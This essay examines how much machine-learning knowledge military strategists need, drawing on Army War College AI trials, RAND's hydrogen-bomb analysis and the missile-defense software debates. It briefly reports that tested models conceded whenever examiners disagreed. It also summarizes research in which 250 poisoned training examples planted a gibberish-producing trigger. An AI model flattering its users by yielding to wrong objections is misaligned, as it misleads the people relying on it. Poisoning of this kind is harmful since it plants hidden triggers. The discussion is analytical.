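Donovan also apparently had no calculator or mapping program. Suppose Norland's army wants arrival times for 40 trucks that leave at different times and travel at different speeds. A model that writes out the answers directly will probably get some wrong. If it can run code, it can write a short program that does the arithmetic correctly, as ChatGPT has been able to do since 2023, though it might still pick the wrong road. Long-term memory also depends mostly on the surrounding software, which can save notes and give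 them back to the model later.

Wilcox and Pfaff's findings are therefore useful to anyone deciding whether to buy that version of Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf go further, writing that the trials demonstrated that "LLM's lack valid and reliable computational ability". This claim covers a whole class of models but is based on one product without the obvious tool. They concede that the technology has already improved and call their wargame evidence anecdotal.

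Instructors elsewhere worked around the problem with maps. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which AI sped up the work and helped inexperienced planners apply doctrine. It also reports that instructors, apparently in the same exercise, gave the models a map with lettered and numbered squares and a strictly formatted spreadsheet. This left the models with less geography to work out.

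Engineers can be more helpful if they can change the system. For a planning exercise at a Marine Corps school, a Scale AI team trained an experimental model called Hermes on military doctrine, academic literature and other sources, according to MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*. At the War College, the program that paid for the Donovan licenses couldn't pay for further development, so the faults officers found went uncorrected.

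The July trials revealed a different problem. Donovan proposed a plan that ignored resource limits. The players noticed after half an hour, but one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." This is a clear example of automation bias, though only one. In another exercise that month, about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf took this as evidence that such models can't reason abductively. A fairer test would have asked several models, several times each, what important factor the students had overlooked.

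Working with models doesn't always correct mistaken ideas about how they work. Officers in the college's AI literacy program wrote in War Room (2026) that language models "evolve unpredictably through user interaction". A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Its answers may change because the conversation or its saved notes have changed, or because the company has replaced the model. Such replacements are a real problem for an army that needs consistent results, but the army can deal with them by insisting on a fixed version.

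The college also tested newer models. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 all passed its oral examination between February and March 2026, without having been given the course materials. Claude averaged 3.98 out of a possible 4.33, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38. The examination tests strategic knowledge and argument rather than movement tables, so these results don't show that the earlier faults were gone.

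The eight examiners knew that they were grading AI. Each also gave several grades for the same performance, so the 57 grades are not independent, and Claude's lead is less certain than it appears from the published statistics. The examiners spoke with the models aloud, and companies often use a different model for voice than for typed questions, so the version numbers may not identify the models the examiners heard.

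During follow-up questioning, all four models tended to concede when an examiner disagreed, a weakness that a written test could easily have missed. When an examiner challenged Claude on a planning error, it answered, "Of course. You're right." The examiner was right in that case, but a staff officer's objections will sometimes be wrong, so the examination would be worth repeating with some mistaken objections.

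## How much machine learning a strategist needs to know

Testing a language model properly takes weeks, and a strategist who writes about deterrence, China and the defense budget in the same year can't do it for every claim about AI. They usually have to rely on what they have read or on people they trust. Scholars disagree about how much machine learning a strategist needs to know to do so safely.

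### What scholars have asked for

Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, sets the highest standard. He thinks scholars of AI should spend "as much time reading computer science journals as IR [international relations] ones". He would keep the existing theories, and thinks ideas such as the security dilemma, in which one state's weapons frighten another into arming, apply well enough to AI. His main example of what scholars miss is data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data. Computer scientists have written a great deal about how to do it, but almost nobody has written about its political causes and consequences.

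Data poisoning shows how one technical finding can change a political conclusion. If an attacker had to corrupt 1 percent of a language model's training text, that would mean billions of words, and perhaps only a government could do it. But *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 250 poisoned examples were enough. A few people could write 250 web pages in a month, so many more attackers are possible. That experiment only made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and it did not show that so few examples could make a model plan convoys badly. Still, a scholar could have learned all this from one paper or one colleague, so it is a weak reason to spend half of one's reading time on machine learning.

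Wood and colleagues ask for a smaller change, which is that researchers, developers and officials avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the kind of system they mean. Their survey of military systems gives many reasons for this. A maintenance program that learns from past faults may underrate the worst ones, because an aircraft that crashes often takes its data with it. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon search tool, helps staff find the right rule in a body of policy more than 100 times as long as *War and Peace*. Evidence that one of these programs fails doesn't show whether the other works, and neither program has much in common with a drone that picks its own targets.

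Scholars can follow this sensible advice and still generalize too far. Wood and colleagues specify language models, but then write that such systems have no model of the world and that everything they produce is therefore a fabrication that often happens to be true. Like Hunter and Bowen, they infer what a model can do from how it learned. A model's tools also affect what it can do, so scholars often need to name both the version and the tools it had. For some purposes, naming a system is impossible. A navy deciding today how to build a port for 2035, for example, doesn't know which software will run it.

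The strategist could instead leave judgments about capability to people who evaluate AI systems for a living. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this position. The paper is about regulating weapons, and it calls for AI researchers to be involved at every stage and for officials to judge a system by how it behaves in tests rather than by labels such as "fully autonomous".

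This would spare strategists most of the machine learning, but the evaluators would need their help. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon whose model was trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe, so it may do badly in the tropics. Someone who knows where the army expects to fight has to tell the testers to include the tropics, and a strategist who receives a score of 94 percent has to know enough to ask what tests produced it.

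### Learning to talk with specialists

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the knowledge needed for such conversations interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a technical field competently with its practitioners without being able to practice it. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, contrasts it with contributory expertise, which the people who do the field's work have. Interactional expertise is common in science. The manager of a big physics project has to choose between technologies without building any of them, and reviewers judge papers on methods they have never used. Collins sat in on meetings at the US National Science Foundation where people settled technical questions by discussing the results of other people's calculations and experiments.

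Collins and Evans test for this expertise with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge questions two hidden people, one who has the experience in question and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell them apart. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006), color-blind people, who had spent their whole lives among people who talk about color, did well at passing for people with normal color vision. People with normal vision had no such practice with color blindness and were easier to catch when they pretended to be color-blind.

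In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) posed as a gravitational-wave physicist and answered eight technical questions set by a physicist. The marks were close to those of real gravitational-wave physicists and clearly better than those of other physicists and of sociologists. So a person can talk like a specialist without having done a specialist's work, at least after enough exposure. Collins became fluent only in the late 1990s, about 25 years after first interviewing people in the field in 1972, and during a period of going to most of its conferences.

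Collins doubts that reading alone would have worked. Someone who perseveres with the journals but never meets the specialists gets what Collins calls primary source knowledge. Everyone in the field ignores some published papers that look just like the others in a journal, and an outsider can't tell which ones. This is a problem for Burton's advice about journals, but less so for his suggestion that security scholars work more with people from other disciplines.

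But a strategist doesn't need to know as much as an engineer. In the Army War College's trials, one of the most useful questions would have been whether Donovan had a calculator. Anyone who talked regularly with people who build such products would probably have asked that, and could have learned to do so in much less than 25 years.

Learning to talk like specialists doesn't give a strategist knowledge that the specialists lack. AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics, and a scholar who had learned to talk exactly like them would probably have done the same. Collins, who had published a book about AI in 1990, wrote in the 2016 article that fluent speech was "a distant dream" in real computing. Many AI researchers would have agreed at the time, six years before ChatGPT appeared.

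### What RAND had to know about the hydrogen bomb

Strategists have faced an unfamiliar technology before. Late in 1951 Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, told RAND that bombs with yields of 1 to 25 megatons might be available within a few years. A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, about fifty times what the Nagasaki bomb released. The people who worked out what this meant included the physicist Ernst Plesset, the political scientist Bernard Brodie, and Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division.

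It was fairly new for them to work in the same building. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (2026), the RAND mathematician Olaf Helmer worried in 1947 that the organization had too limited an outlook, because military problems also involved questions for economists and political scientists. He was concerned about the scientists' ignorance of politics.

Brodie needed surprisingly little physics to assess the hydrogen bomb. *Military Implications of Nuclear Weapon Developments* (Brodie, 1953) concentrates on whether existing aircraft could carry the new bombs, how much energy they would release, and what each would cost compared with a fission bomb. None of this requires knowing how to make hydrogen fuse, but a strategist who got the weight badly wrong would have reached the wrong conclusions. The device the United States tested in November 1952 weighed more than 60 tons,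 too much for any bomber, so it mattered a great deal that Los Alamos expected later bombs to weigh between 6 and 40 tons.

The yield changed the strategy because it made accuracy matter less. RAND's team estimated the chance that one bomb would destroy a hard target, such as some steel plants. Good accuracy meant that half of all bombs fell within 3,000 feet of the target, and poor accuracy meant that half fell within 8,000 feet.

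| Bomb | Good accuracy | Poor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons (fission) | 30% | 5% |
| 25 megatons (hydrogen) | 100% | 80% |

American crews had experience of long-range bombing that Soviet crews lacked. This was a big advantage with fission bombs but would matter much less with hydrogen bombs, so Hitch and Capron (1952), in *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, concluded that the Soviet Union would gain more if both countries got the hydrogen bomb. They also thought it had become centrally important to protect America's bombers so that they could retaliate. RAND's summary report concluded that total victory in war might become "an obsolete concept".

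These conclusions didn't depend on precise physics. Hitch and Capron estimated that 50 bombs on Soviet cities, with no warning and no shelters, would kill 22.4 million people if each bomb yielded 5 megatons and 25.2 million if each yielded 25 megatons. A fivefold increase in yield raised the estimated death toll by about an eighth. The physicists had also greatly overstated the gamma radiation in an earlier RAND estimate, but correcting the mistake made little difference because blast and heat caused most of the deaths anyway.

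Radioactive fallout, which the team left out, could have made more difference. The report lists only blast, heat and gamma rays as the ways in which nuclear weapons destroy. In March 1954 an American test spread dangerous fallout over thousands of square miles of the Pacific. Hitch and Capron had calculated that if the United States chose plants well away from the big cities, it could destroy nearly 80 percent of Soviet steel, petroleum and aluminum capacity while killing "only" about 7 million people, but fallout could have drifted into those cities.

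Organizations can also fail to use what their experts know. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes how American war planners left fire out of their damage estimates for decades, even though RAND's team expected hydrogen bombs to cause huge firestorms. In Eden's calculation, as described by the National Security Archive, fire from a single high-yield weapon over the Pentagon would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast. Teaching the planners more physics wouldn't necessarily have helped, because some of their colleagues already knew it.

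### The software that others left out of missile defense

A missile defense has minutes to detect incoming warheads, distinguish them from decoys and guide interceptors to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* explains that this is a problem of information as well as physics. The defense depends on very complex software, and a faster computer doesn't ensure that the software interprets the radar data correctly.

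In 1961 Richard Morse, who directed the US Army's research and development, told Congress that no "competent technical person that I know" questioned any part of Nike Zeus, an early missile defense. Lin (2026) quotes this in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, along with a 1966 statement by the secretary of the Army that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike Zeus's successor. The Army eventually opened one missile defense site in 1975 and closed it within months, because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack.

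Morse's statement depended on whom he knew. Physicists who advised the president had already doubted that Zeus could tell warheads from decoys, but even they had less to say about software. In *Arguments that Count*, Slayton compares how physicists and computer scientists argued about missile defense from 1949 to 2012, and finds that each group's discipline shaped its view of the risks. Physicists could calculate how far a radar would see, or show that a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space. In the 1960s, computer experts had few arguments of this kind and relied mostly on their experience of large programs going wrong.

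This experience was very relevant, because someone who had spent years repairing large programs would immediately think of a problem that a good physicist might not. Engineers can guard against a broken radar by building more radars. If each of three radars fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. But three computers running the same faulty program will all make the same mistake at once. Programmers usually find such mistakes by using a program in real conditions, and nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to test this one.

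According to Science Codex's *Who Speaks For Science?*, an article on Slayton's research, people easily dismissed the computer experts of the 1960s as pessimists. By the 1980s these experts had mathematical models of complex systems, more prestige and more seats on Pentagon panels. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from one of those panels, which was advising on "Star Wars", President Reagan's planned defense against Soviet missiles. Parnas said that nobody could write reliable software for the system. This time the objection reached the front page of the New York Times. Lin made a similar case that December in Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*.

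The computer scientists weren't necessarily right about every kind of missile defense. Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, calls their argument plausible but disputes it, and plenty of software works well enough despite its bugs. How well the software has to work depends on what the defense is for. Suppose Sudland fires one warhead at each of Norland's 100 missile silos, and a flawed defense stops half of them. Norland keeps 50 missiles, which may be enough to deter the attack. If Sudland aims the same 100 warheads at cities, 50 get through, and the defense has failed. A moderate software problem therefore ruins the case for defending cities but perhaps not silos.

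A lack of computer scientists doesn't fully explain the officials' confidence. Lin's explanations include rivalry between the armed services, wishful thinking, and program managers who exaggerate to get money. A Physics World review criticizes Slayton's book for not dealing with funding and lobbying. Lin recommends independent reviews, which would help with both the lack of expertise and the conflicts of interest if the reviewers have the right knowledge and no stake in the program.

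### Why AI is harder to summarize

RAND could express most of what mattered about the hydrogen bomb as a weight, a yield and a price. No similar set of figures exists for a language model. The latest models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades but do poorly at choosing between two research proposals, and an average of the two scores would misrepresent both abilities.

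Facts about AI also go out of date faster. RAND's team reported its results about four months after hearing from Los Alamos, and strategists could use the main figures for years. At the average rate Roodman and Bye found, the price of a given level of AI performance falls by more than half in four months, so an equally careful study of AI might need new figures while its team was still presenting it.

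The hydrogen bomb also made skill less important, as the Soviet case showed, whereas most AI systems still aren't worth much unless institutions adopt them well. A strategist therefore has to estimate both what a system can do and how well an institution will adopt it.

### Which technical facts change the conclusion

The two precedents suggest that a strategist needs to know a technical fact to the extent that the strategic conclusion depends on it. The strategist can test this by varying the fact across the range that informed people consider plausible and checking whether the conclusion changes. Hitch and Capron's conclusion didn't change between 5 and 25 megatons, so they didn't need to know which figure was right.

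The same can be done for AI with a simple formula and invented figures. Let

F = L + S − N

where L is Norland's model lead, the number of months by which it gets a model before Sudland gets an equally good one. S is the time that Sudland takes to adopt such a model, and N is the time that Norland takes. F is Norland's fielding advantage. If F is positive, Norland has the model in ordinary use first, and if it is negative, Sudland does.

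Suppose Norland needs 24 months for adoption and Sudland needs 12. Then F = L − 12, so Sudland is first if Norland's lead is under 12 months. If adoption takes Norland 3 months and Sudland 2, then F = L − 1, and Norland is first if its lead is more than one month.

Now suppose the experts' estimates of Norland's lead range from 3 to 9 months. Across that whole range, Sudland is first with the slow adoption times (F is between −9 and −3) and Norland is first with the fast ones (F is between 2 and 8). The strategist therefore needs to find out which adoption times to expect, because settling the experts' disagreement would not change who is first in either case.

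This is partly a technical question, because AI may speed up adoption. Suppose Norland's lead is 5 months and AI speeds up both navies' adoption by the same factor. The gap between their adoption times starts at 12 months and has to fall below 5, so adoption must become more than 2.4 times as fast. Norland would then need less than 10 months instead of 24. The strategist can ask an engineer who has installed such systems whether that is possible. This is much easier to answer than how good AI will be in 2030, and even a rough answer may be enough.

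Sometimes the test shows that the strategist can stop asking about AI. Suppose Norland spends 9 of its 24 months waiting for the government to approve the budget, Sudland spends 3 of its 12 the same way, and AI can't shorten either wait. Even if AI did everything else instantly in both countries, Norland would still take 6 months longer than Sudland, so a 5-month lead wouldn't be enough, and Norland's strategists should study the budget process instead.

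The test's main weakness is that it covers only facts that somebody has thought to include. Varying the yield wouldn't have revealed fallout to RAND, nor would varying a radar's range have revealed a bug. A strategist who attributes Norland's lead to research talent may forget that Sudland could reduce L to almost nothing by stealing the model, or that being first is of little use if the software doesn't work.

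The strategist should show the whole argument to specialists and ask what is missing. It helps if the specialists do different kinds of work, such as training models and installing them in ports, and if none of them is selling the system. The strategist then needs enough machine learning to explain the argument in terms the specialists can criticize, and to follow their criticism. This is much less than Collins knew about gravitational waves, and regular contact with specialists is probably a better way to learn it than decades of reading computer science journals. A short course could be a reasonable start, but what it teaches about current systems will soon be out of date.

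### Questions about capability

An accurate average can mislead a decision-maker if it answers the wrong question. American Heritage describes how the physicist Patrick Blackett joined Britain's Coastal Command in 1941, when its aircraft were sinking few German submarines. Crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet because a submarine usually saw the plane two minutes before it arrived and could dive that far. That was true on average, but pilots could no longer locate a submarine at that depth and would almost certainly miss it. The submarines they could hit had noticed the plane late and were only about 25 feet down. Blackett's team recommended setting the charges to 25 feet, and the results improved so much that captured German crews suspected a new explosive.

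A strategist should be able to answer the following questions about an AI system, or get someone else to answer them.

- **Reliability:** How often does this version, with these tools, do the task correctly, and when does it fail? Norland may conclude that software with a 90 percent success rate lets it manage with fewer convoy planners. That conclusion collapses if most of the failures come during a blockade.
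- **Cost:** What does a finished task cost, including the time people spend checking it? A low enough figure would overturn the view that only rich states can use the system widely, and a high checking cost could overturn the view that it saves staff.
- **Rate of improvement:** How much better is the system likely to be when the decision takes effect? If models could plan convoys well in two years, a poor test result today is a weak reason to start a five-year program to train more planners.
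- **Access by rivals:** How soon could Sudland build, buy, copy or steal something as good? A short time would overturn the conclusion that Norland's model gives it a lasting advantage. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) describe the release of China's DeepSeek in 2025 as a shock to US policymakers, who had assumed that China couldn't produce competitive AI at scale.
- **Effect on adoption time:** How much of the work of putting the system into use can the system do itself? If the answer is most of it, the better-organized navy may no longer be first, and a small lead in models could decide the matter.
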